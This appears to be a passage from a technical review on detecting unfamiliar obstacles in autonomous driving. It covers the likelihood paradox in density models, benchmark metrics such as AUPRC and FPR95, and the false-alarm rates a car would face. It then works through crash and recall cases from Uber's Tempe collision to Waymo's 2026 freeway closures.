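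### Scale, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger networks trained on more varied images did better. On ImageNet-OOD, with the threshold set the same way, maximum logit accepted 80% of unfamiliar images for a standard network, ResNet-50, and 45% for the largest version of DINOv2. Even for that version, the oracle's error was more than 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that scale does not solve the problem, but nearly halving the misses is a considerable improvement.

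Their objection to ensembles is more fundamental, because with unlimited familiar data the networks should stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing one network's last layer with a range of plausible last layers, and detection got worse as they added familiar data. The result may not fully apply to separately trained networks, which can agree on all the training data and still disagree elsewhere.

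Outlier exposure improved detection in most of the tests on new classes, though not when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. But it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training images. This is a serious problem for a car, because training it to be unsure about mattresses could make it worse at recognising pedestrians at dusk.

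Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar limit. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural remedy, but only when the examples represent what the system will encounter. They say this is often unrealistic in autonomous driving.

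### Why density models prefer foreign images

Density models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, even though they seem better suited to the task because they do not have to choose between known labels. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured the average number of bits per colour value that it needed to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical familiar picture.

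This result, often called the likelihood paradox, also appeared in two other kinds of density model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the AUROC for this pair of datasets falls below 0.10, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would correct this case only because house numbers are the simpler images. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower density, so reversing its score would rank those pictures as more familiar than house numbers.

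Part of the explanation is that a high density does not mean a high probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over an interval of length 1, and the other 0.1% over an interval of length 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the long interval and 10 in the short one, but the model would generate a value from the short one only about once in a thousand samples. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that simple images are like the short interval because they vary in fewer ways. Their detector accepts an image only if its density is high and the model also allows enough variation around it. It matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same kinds of model.

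Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose rejecting inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations away from it. The test worked on several of the difficult pairs of datasets. Li and colleagues object that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. For example, a point at the centre is highly unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its coordinates.

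These explanations concern how models spread probability, but even a perfect density model would not be enough. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how the data are represented. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If one records z = x² instead, the density at the first point is nine times that at the second, although the inputs are the same. The ratio of two models' densities at the same point doesn't have this problem, because the change affects both equally. The likelihood-ratio method of Shoeb and colleagues avoids the problem in this way, but it needs a model of obstacles as well as one of free road.

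Researchers still disagree about why models favour simple images so consistently. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that flows concentrate on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unfamiliar images may share. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the preference in several different kinds of model. They also trained two models on a single, highly complex picture. The resulting rankings of the CIFAR-10 test images still correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with those from models trained on the full dataset, with simple images at the top. DINOv2 was an exception on these small pictures, and Lu and colleagues offer no final explanation. If the preference also holds for street scenes, smooth floodwater could receive a higher density than an ordinary hedge.

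### Three replies

Defenders of OOD scores can reply that the impossibility theorems concern worst cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data has helpful properties. This is a reasonable answer to the theorems, since nobody chooses fallen cargo to defeat a particular network. It is a weaker answer to Li and colleagues, whose dogs and striped textures are ordinary images. It also doesn't apply to the 50% error in the ten-interval example, which is an average. A detector can do better only if unfamiliar inputs are more likely in some places than others and its design reflects this.

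Physical geometry provides a regularity that can make unforeseen obstacles detectable from familiar data alone. Suppose the surface of a clear road always measures within 5 cm of the plane that the software fits to it, and every obstacle worth braking for rises at least 15 cm above that plane. The 10 cm gap between these limits makes detection learnable using one dimension, height, instead of hundreds. This approach has strong support for solid objects at short range. At 100 metres, a slight error in the estimated slope of the road can close the gap, and floodwater does not produce one at any range. A height test also detects obstacles rather than unfamiliar inputs, so its success doesn't show that a network can recognise the limits of its own training.

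The remaining reply is that general-purpose networks have learned far more than the known classes. A network trained on varied photographs has probably learned to separate cats from dogs, even if a developer later uses it only to classify cats, aeroplanes and trucks. Li and colleagues accept that broad training generally improves detection, and their results for DINOv2 support this.

How a network was first trained also affects how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer to classify CIFAR-10, and used ImageNet-like objects as the unfamiliar inputs. With maximum softmax, a network first trained on labelled images reached an AUROC of 0.96, while one first trained without labels reached only 0.69, though both classified CIFAR-10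 with about 90% accuracy. Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels groups the objects of each class together, while training without labels scatters them, so some land among the known classes. They recommend comparing the general-purpose features directly, without using the boundaries between known classes.

In these tests, the networks had already learned from similar objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, raises the same concern about CLIP, whose training images inevitably overlap with the everyday objects in common tests. It recommends specialised test images, such as tissue samples and satellite photographs. The evidence supports using general-purpose features as a practical aid but does not show that a system can detect things absent from all its training data.

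### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would control everything the network learns from. Researchers could choose several families of object, such as mattresses, ladders and tarpaulins, and train three networks of the same design for each family. The first would learn only from ordinary driving data. The second would also learn from a large general collection of images with the whole family removed, and the third would learn from the driving data and the same collection with the family left in. None would train on stand-in obstacles, and the researchers would set each alarm threshold using ordinary driving data before testing on real objects from the family.

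If the network trained on a general collection without mattresses detected them nearly as well as the network whose collection included them, and much better than the network trained only on driving, broad experience would carry over to new things. If it did no better than the driving-only network, the apparent success of general-purpose features would depend on training on similar objects. Good results from the driving-only network would support the second view in its strongest form. An oracle fitted to each network's features would show whether a failure came from the features or from the score.

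The removal would have to be thorough, including even mattresses that appear in the background of bedroom photographs and aren't mentioned in any caption. It would also have to cover the familiar data used to fit the detector. Balachandran describes a test that treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them and the detector's familiar data included them. The detector scored 0.326, which appeared to be a disastrous failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same method scored 0.911.

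## Do benchmark results predict performance on the road?

The theory does not predict how often a given detector will find a mattress on a real road, so researchers test detectors on images of obstacles. On the best-known of these tests, the leading methods score about 95%. A carmaker needs to know how often a car with such a detector would stop for the mattress and how often it would brake for nothing, but the published scores don't directly measure either.

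### What the scores measure

The software locates obstacles by flagging pixels whose OOD score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the software flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC, like the closely related average precision (AP), averages precision over all levels of recall, so it does not depend on any one threshold. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 100%, while random scoring gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of pixels that are obstacles, which is under 1% in most road tests.

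FPR95 instead gives the share of normal pixels that the software flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues consider this measure more relevant to safety.

Both measures count pixels, which favours large obstacles. If a nearby fridge covers 20,000 pixels and a distant brick covers 100, a detector that finds only the fridge has a recall of 99.5%. Some tests therefore also score whole objects. Suppose an obstacle covers 400 pixels and the software flags a region of 400 pixels, 300 of them on the obstacle. Together the two cover 500 pixels, so the overlap is 300 / 500 = 60%. The obstacle counts as found if the overlap exceeds a set limit, and a flagged region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on any obstacle. The F1 score combines these counts:

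F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

A detector that finds 8 of 10 obstacles and raises 4 false alarms scores 16 / 22, or 73%.

### The main datasets

The 95% scores come from the obstacle track in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which Chan, Lis and colleagues published in 2021. The track has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland, showing 388 obstacles of 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some images show snow or darkness. The labels are secret, so researchers submit their results to a server, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. A separate anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, in which animals and unusual vehicles can appear anywhere in the scene.

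LostAndFound is an older set of German street videos, recorded in clear weather with a camera setup similar to that of Cityscapes. It originally counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes includes both. Chan and colleagues removed them to make LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,043 images and 1,709 labelled objects. These objects belong to only seven types, and many are the same box in successive video frames.

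Fishyscapes relabels part of LostAndFound and adds a set with pasted objects. The survey leaves out Fishyscapes partly because these pasted objects resemble those used in outlier exposure. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabels images from Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan so that every object counts separately. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* covers lidar. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) adds virtual objects to real Waymo recordings from five cameras and lidar.

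### High scores that do not carry over

The survey compares methods on the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. In the table below, "segment ratio" is the method that compares SAM segments with examples of road and obstacles. UEM also uses a likelihood ratio but computes it in a module added to an unchanged segmentation network. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
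|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| Segment ratio | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |

Benchmark results have improved greatly since maximum softmax. But RbA, the best method on the obstacle track by both pixel measures, has an FPR95 of 0.08% there and 22.6% on LostAndFound, which is about 280 times higher. On a road region of 500,000 pixels, those rates amount to 400 and about 113,000 wrongly flagged pixels. The average obstacle on the obstacle track covers roughly 2,000 pixels. With one such obstacle in the region and 95% recall, 83% of the flagged pixels would lie on the obstacle at the lower rate, and less than 2% at the higher rate.

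RbA's AUPRC on LostAndFound is still a respectable 79%, because the method finds most obstacle pixels with few errors. Detecting the last few per cent, which probably belong to small or inconspicuous objects, requires a very low threshold. These pixels have little effect on AUPRC, but a fast car has to detect small objects while they are still far ahead.

FPR95 can mislead too. The segment method missed more than 5% of the obstacle pixels in LostAndFound altogether, so it could reach 95% recall only by flagging the entire road. This gave it the worst possible FPR95, although it had the best F1 score on both datasets. A carmaker choosing from the LostAndFound results would pick a different method depending on whether it used AUPRC, FPR95 or F1.

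Newer methods have barely raised the top score. In a 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, the best AP on the obstacle track is 95.3%, from MultiShiftSeg, and the lowest FPR95 is 0.05%, from OoDDINO. The comparison also lists RbA at 91.8%, more than 3 points below the figure in the survey, presumably for a different version. That gap is many times larger than the improvement in the top score since 2025. Their own method, LARAD, leads the anomaly track with 96.6% but reaches 90.6% on obstacles. On the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, it scores 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD.

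Scores fall much further when the sensor changes. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of RbA adapted to lidar has an average precision of 1.6% on STU. The underlying network also differs, so the comparison is rough, but an excellent result on camera images does not guarantee a usable lidar detector.

### Scoring only the road

Both tests in the survey ignore everything outside a road area that the organisers have marked. This is reasonable, since a car does not have to brake for a strange sculpture in a garden. But a real car has no such marking and must get the road area from another network, which may itself fail around an unknown object.

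De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested a smaller version of PixOOD on LostAndFound, first scoring only the road and then the whole image. Average precision fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, barely above the roughly 0.1% that random scores would get on whole images. FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%.

This exaggerates the problem somewhat because, as Chan and colleagues note, LostAndFound has labels only for the road and the anomalies, so correctly flagging an unfamiliar object on the pavement counts as a false alarm. Even so, a car using this detector would depend almost entirely on the network that finds the road. Methods designed around the road area have the same dependence. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports strong results for obstacles on the road, but many anomalies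 in its other test images lie on pavements, in vegetation or in the sky, outside the area the method searches.

The railway dataset OSDaR-AR, which has 1,800 images of real railway scenes with virtual obstacles added, avoids the problem by scoring whole images. The best version of PixOOD that de Martino and colleagues tried reached an average precision of 56.8% and an FPR95 of 29.8%.

### Small and distant objects

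When the obstacle track scores whole objects, it discards flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. This removes specks of noise, but Shoeb and colleagues object that it also hides scattered false alarms and gives no credit for finding small objects. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object about 35 cm square covers 50 pixels at 100 metres.

OoDIS scores objects down to 10 pixels, or about 16 cm square at that distance, and averages results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. UGainS, the best of the three methods originally tested, scores 25%, or 43% when an overlap of 50% is enough. This result is mediocre even though UGainS gets its anomaly scores from RbA, which ranks near the top of another test. Part of the drop comes from requiring accurate outlines, which a car does not need in order to brake.

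Choices the developer makes after training can also cause a detector to miss small objects. In the WayPOP tests, Mohan and colleagues had Mask2Anomaly discard unknown regions under 1,024 pixels. At the same focal length, an object 1.6 metres square covers that many pixels at 100 metres. De Martino and colleagues got PixOOD to process 75 images per second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but with images 640 pixels wide, whereas the 87.5% score came from images 2,048 pixels wide. An object covering 50 pixels in the larger image covers about 5 in the smaller one.

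Lidar tests have a similar limit. STU's labels extend to 150 metres, but the benchmark scores only the nearest 50 metres because the older dataset its methods also train on has no labels beyond that. The benchmark also leaves out objects with fewer than five lidar points.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers known

AUPRC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold, but a car needs one to decide whether to brake or carry on. To score whole objects, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. A carmaker cannot choose a threshold this way because it has no labels for obstacles that nobody has encountered yet. Shoeb and colleagues add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, which this procedure conceals.

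Shoeb and colleagues' segment method avoids the problem by using a fixed likelihood ratio of 1 as its threshold. They argue that even the best pixel threshold often leaves an obstacle in fragments, so the output needs further processing before a planner can use it. The method's high F1 scores support their argument.

WayPOP requires developers to choose their settings on separate recordings. Mohan and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and minimum size for RbA on those recordings. The choice had a moderate effect, with RbA's score for unknown objects ranging from 18.7 to 22.7 out of 100. More worryingly, they could not get meaningful results from another published method, Prior2Former, despite extensive tuning.

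A unified benchmark presented at AST 2026, a software testing conference, compares nine detectors on real and simulated driving images, reporting F1 at five thresholds, AUPRC and running time. Detectors based on distance in feature space did best overall, followed closely by density models. The benchmark creates its unfamiliar images by changing the weather or adding disturbances designed to fool a network, so it tests whether a detector notices that the whole image is unusual, not whether it can find an obstacle such as a mattress. On the obstacle track, an early density model has an AUPRC of 0.8%, the lowest of any method in the survey. A developer who chose a density model for its weather results could therefore get a very poor obstacle detector.

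### Staged scenes and known classes

Researchers placed most test obstacles on the road themselves. In the obstacle track, road surrounds every object, so no obstacle is half hidden behind a parked car or lies across the kerb. Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their main experiments because they differed so much from the training images. OoDIS seems to include them, since it uses 412 images from this track, which equals the 327 from the main experiments plus these 85.

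The STU team placed objects on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic, then drove past at no more than 50 km/h. Only 2 of STU's 70 recordings with anomalies show objects the team came across in ordinary traffic, such as a bucket on a motorway. These sensible precautions meant that hardly any recordings show debris approached at motorway speed with other cars around it.

WayPOP gets closer to ordinary traffic by rendering about 670 different objects into Waymo's recordings, with matching light, shadows and lidar measurements. It scores methods by panoptic quality, which multiplies an F1 score for finding objects by the average overlap between the found objects' predicted and true outlines. The best method, PoDS, has a panoptic quality of 34.6%, from an F1 of 43% and an average overlap of 80%, while RbA gets 31.9%. Both methods outline the objects they find quite well, so the low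 scores come mostly from missed objects and false alarms. The objects never move, though, and a few overlap with passing vehicles, which is physically impossible.

Tests that score only unknown objects also don't measure whether a detector has become less accurate on known ones. In the survey, training on stand-in obstacles reduced accuracy on known classes by 1.6 percentage points for one method and 2.5 for RbA. LARAD avoids this loss by leaving the original network unchanged, and WayPOP reveals any loss by scoring both known and unknown objects. Mask2Anomaly has the highest WayPOP score on known objects, 46.9%, but scores only 27.5% on unknown ones. PoDS scores about 2 points lower on known objects and 7 points higher on unknown ones.

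Retraining can also improve some scores while making FPR95 much worse. When Zhang and colleagues let their lidar network change during the last stage of training, its accuracy on known classes rose from 53% to 79%, and its average precision on anomalies rose from 35.7% to 40.0%. But FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 51.8%, so finding 95% of the anomalous points would have meant flagging about half of the normal ones.

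### How rarity multiplies false alarms

Every image in the obstacle track contains an obstacle, whereas a car may drive for hours without meeting one. Suppose a car processes ten frames a second for ten hours, which is 360,000 frames, and an obstacle appears in just one of them. A detector that catches 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal frames sounds excellent. It would produce about 360 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alarm is real is

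0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001 × 359,999) ≈ 0.0026

or about one in 380.

Pixel scores do not show how many frames contain a false alarm. On a road region of 500,000 pixels, an FPR95 of 0.08% could mean a 400-pixel false alarm in every frame, which would make the detector useless, or a 40,000-pixel false alarm in only one frame in every hundred.

Tracking over time helps a great deal because a real obstacle stays in view. Suppose the car brakes only if the detector flags the same place on the road in at least three of five successive frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of catching an obstacle that is visible in all five rises from 95% to 99.9%. The chance of three false alarms in five frames is about one in 100 million, so the car would brake for no reason less than once in 2,000 hours. Waiting for the third detection delays braking by at least 0.2 seconds.

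In practice, false alarms cluster just as missed obstacles do. A patch of fresh tar looks the same in every frame until the car has passed it. If a tenth of the 360 false alarms come from such patches, and each patch causes five in a row, about seven needless braking events remain in ten hours. Removing them requires a different kind of evidence, such as a lidar measurement showing that the tar is flat.

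Tracking unknown objects is also hard even with perfect outlines. When Mohan and colleagues gave the tracking program DEVA perfect outlines for every object in WayPOP, it scored 61.6 out of 100 for how consistently it recognised the same unknown object over time and across cameras. With outlines from RbA, it scored 25.5. A car can manage with less consistent tracking, because it only needs to follow the obstacle in its lane for half a second. Most older image tests do not measure even such brief tracking. Yan and Elger point to a newer synthetic video dataset whose measures include consistency over time and the effect of processing delays.

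### Needless braking in cars on sale

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking already sometimes brake for obstacles that aren't there, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The same month it began investigating Honda's Accord and CR-V, and in 2024 it widened that investigation to about 3 million cars. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars because their software could detect an obstacle that did not exist.

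These cases show that regulators and carmakers treat false alarms as a safety defect, not just an annoyance. They do not show how often such cars brake needlessly, since many drivers never complain and some complaints may describe justified braking. They also do not show that unfamiliar inputs were the cause. A car that brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours makes that mistake about once in 36 million frames, which is a far stricter standard than 0.1% of frames. Software can meet this standard partly by ignoring doubtful detections, including some real obstacles.

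How much needless braking is acceptable depends on how many crashes the detector prevents. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in STU. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year in that period, so there was about one such crash per 60 million miles, or per 2 million hours at an average of 30 mph. A detector that prevented all of these crashes but braked needlessly once every 1,000 hours would brake needlessly 2,000 times for each crash it prevented. It would reduce the total number of crashes only if fewer than one in 2,000 needless braking events caused a crash. That seems likely on an empty road but is much less certain in dense motorway traffic.

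The US emergency-braking standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 tests for needless braking in only two situations, when a car drives over a steel plate and when it drives between two parked cars. A car could pass both tests and still brake for steam, shadows or a plastic bag.

### Measuring the driving instead

Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how OOD segmentation affects planning. The effect of segmentation errors depends on things that pixel scores don't measure, such as whether the misclassified pixels lie in the car's path. The right response also depends on the obstacle, since an animal is more likely than lost cargo to move into the car's path.

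Two of the studies behind the fifth view do measure driving outcomes: the runway tests by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, and the CARLA tests of corrected perception. Their results are better evidence about safety than any AUPRC, but they all come from simulators, and neither study tested the detectors that lead the road benchmarks. The results therefore cannot show whether a higher benchmark score leads to better driving.

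Researchers could test this by connecting each of about ten detectors with published scores to the same car, planner and brakes. The developers would have to fix their detectors' thresholds beforehand, using only ordinary driving data. An independent team would then place soft replicas of unfamiliar objects on a closed track, at different distances, speeds and light levels, and record whether the car stopped or steered round them. If a detector succeeded in all 59 of 59 independent trials, the team could be 95% confident that its true success rate in those conditions was above 95%.

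Needless braking would take much longer to measure, but most of the work could be done without a track. The team could run the same detectors and planner on recordings of ordinary traffic and count how often each detector would have caused the car to brake for nothing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours with no needless braking, which a modest fleet can record in a few weeks. If the detectors ranked in roughly the same order on the track and in traffic as on the benchmarks, developers could keep using benchmark images to choose between them. Otherwise, a gain of a point or two in AUPRC would not justify putting a new detector in a car.

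## Do failures on the road come from missing the obstacle or from misjudging it?

The road benchmarks test whether a detector finds an unfamiliar object, so they are a good guide to safety only if missed objects cause the failures that matter. Crash investigations and recall filings provide a way to check this, because some record what the vehicle's software computed before the failure.

A failure can begin at any of four stages. Sensing fails if no sensor receives a usable signal from the hazard. Recognition fails if the signal arrives but the software gives it a wrong label or none. Judgement fails if the software has a usable description of the hazard but predicts the wrong movement or ranks the danger too low. Response fails if the car acts too late or does the wrong thing. Better detectors would do little to prevent failures of judgement and response.

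### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's recorded data, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is far more detailed than any recall filing.

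Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (20 m/s). With a half-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's software allowed, the car needed about 39 metres to stop, so the sensors had detected her early enough. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the software interpreted the sensor readings.

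| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software assumed that an object labelled "other" was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never predicted that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

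At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers about 6 metres in the time between the first and last rows of the table. A program that kept only her positions, with no label, could have projected her into the car's lane. The "other" label gave the software the "none of these" option that a closed-set model lacks, but this didn't help because the rest of the system treated objects labelled "other" as things that would not move.

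The response also failed after the software identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to keep false alarms from causing emergency stops. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision when the delay ended, the car was designed only to sound a warning and slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of identification would have cut the impact speed to roughly 16 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

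Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to handle such emergencies. She was looking at her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor safety practices contributed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

### A backwards pickup, a pole and a row of gates

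Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix in December 2023, a few minutes apart. The pickup was being towed in an unusual position, facing backwards and sticking out across the lanes. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The software must have detected a vehicle to make that prediction, so it misjudged the pickup rather than missing it.

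In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Waymo recalled the software in 672 cars. It attributed the crash to the software assigning the pole a low "damage score" and to the map lacking the hard edge of the alley.

A planner needs something like a damage score because it must sometimes drive through steam or over a plastic bag. Suppose it multiplies the probability that an object is there by the harm of hitting it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, it gives the pole a probability of 0.98 and a harm of 0.01, so the expected harm is 0.0098. If the penalty for steering around the pole is 0.05, the planner drives straight on. It would do the same at a probability of 1, because the expected harm would rise only to 0.01. With the harm set at 0.9, the expected harm would be about 0.88, and the planner would steer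 around the pole. A car can therefore detect a solid object and still hit it because it underestimates the harm.

The 2025 recall is harder to assign to a stage. It covered 1,212 cars and followed 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars already had new software by the time of the filing. The American Bazaar (2026) lists this recall and the one involving the pole among Waymo's earlier recalls. A thin chain can fall between laser beams, so some of the collisions may have been failures of sensing. A gate reflects plenty of laser light, so a failure of recognition or judgement is more likely there. Waymo's public description groups all the barriers together, so it doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

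### Floodwater that the car detected

The flood filing is clearer about whether the car missed the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water that might be impossible to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for this behaviour.

Slowing down would have been right for a shallow puddle. Neither cameras nor lidar measures the depth of still water, so the planner has to choose without that information. Suppose one flooded lane in 20 is too deep, and losing control in it is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, driving on has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and stopping has at most 1. The car should therefore stop even though the lane is probably passable, unless it has other evidence, such as a similar car getting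 through ahead of it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This first step didn't change how the cars respond to water. Waymo decided on a recall four days later, and NHTSA replied that the company still had to supply a final remedy in an amended report. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way works only as well as the forecast, and it doesn't cover slower streets.

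### Closed lanes with room to drive between the cones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of 13 occasions when its cars entered closed freeway sections. One car in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open lane from a closed one.

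Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves unclear whether the software missed the construction zone or recognized it but gave other dangers more priority. One passenger's account fits the second possibility. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near the merge. It may have been trying to avoid traffic, but a passenger cannot tell what the planner was responding to.

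A calculation like the one for the pole illustrates the planner's choice. Suppose that staying in the open lane, close to a merging lorry, carries a penalty of 6. The penalty for entering the other lane is the probability that it is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

| Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 | Enter |
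| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | Stay |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | Enter |

In the top row, the software recognises the closure but gives it too little weight, so a higher penalty solves the problem. In the bottom row, the penalty is high but the software classifies the closed lane as open, so it needs better recognition.

Measuring free space would not have kept the cars out. US guidelines allow crews to place cones up to 55 feet (17 metres) apart where a lane tapers off on a road with a 55 mph speed limit, which leaves ample room for a car. Waymo reported no collisions, so the cars may well have detected the cones as obstacles. They also needed to recognize that a row of cones means nobody should drive between them.

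The 13 entries also represent fewer than 13 independent failures. They happened on only three dates, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks. There may have been as few as three distinct situations, so the count reflects how many cars passed those sites more than how many kinds of closure the software handles badly.

### The June remedy and the November ban

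Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix entries, then lifted the restrictions after changes meant to make its cars more aware of closures. The Bay Area entries followed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo had begun updating cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. All the cars had the new software by 29 June.

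The update addressed both possible causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards. It made cars that enter a zone anyway slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also made changes outside the car to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

This remedy seemed thorough, but the entries resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

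The three entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California freeways, starting on 11 November, until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

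Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all five operating areas that had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, and at the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy. Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

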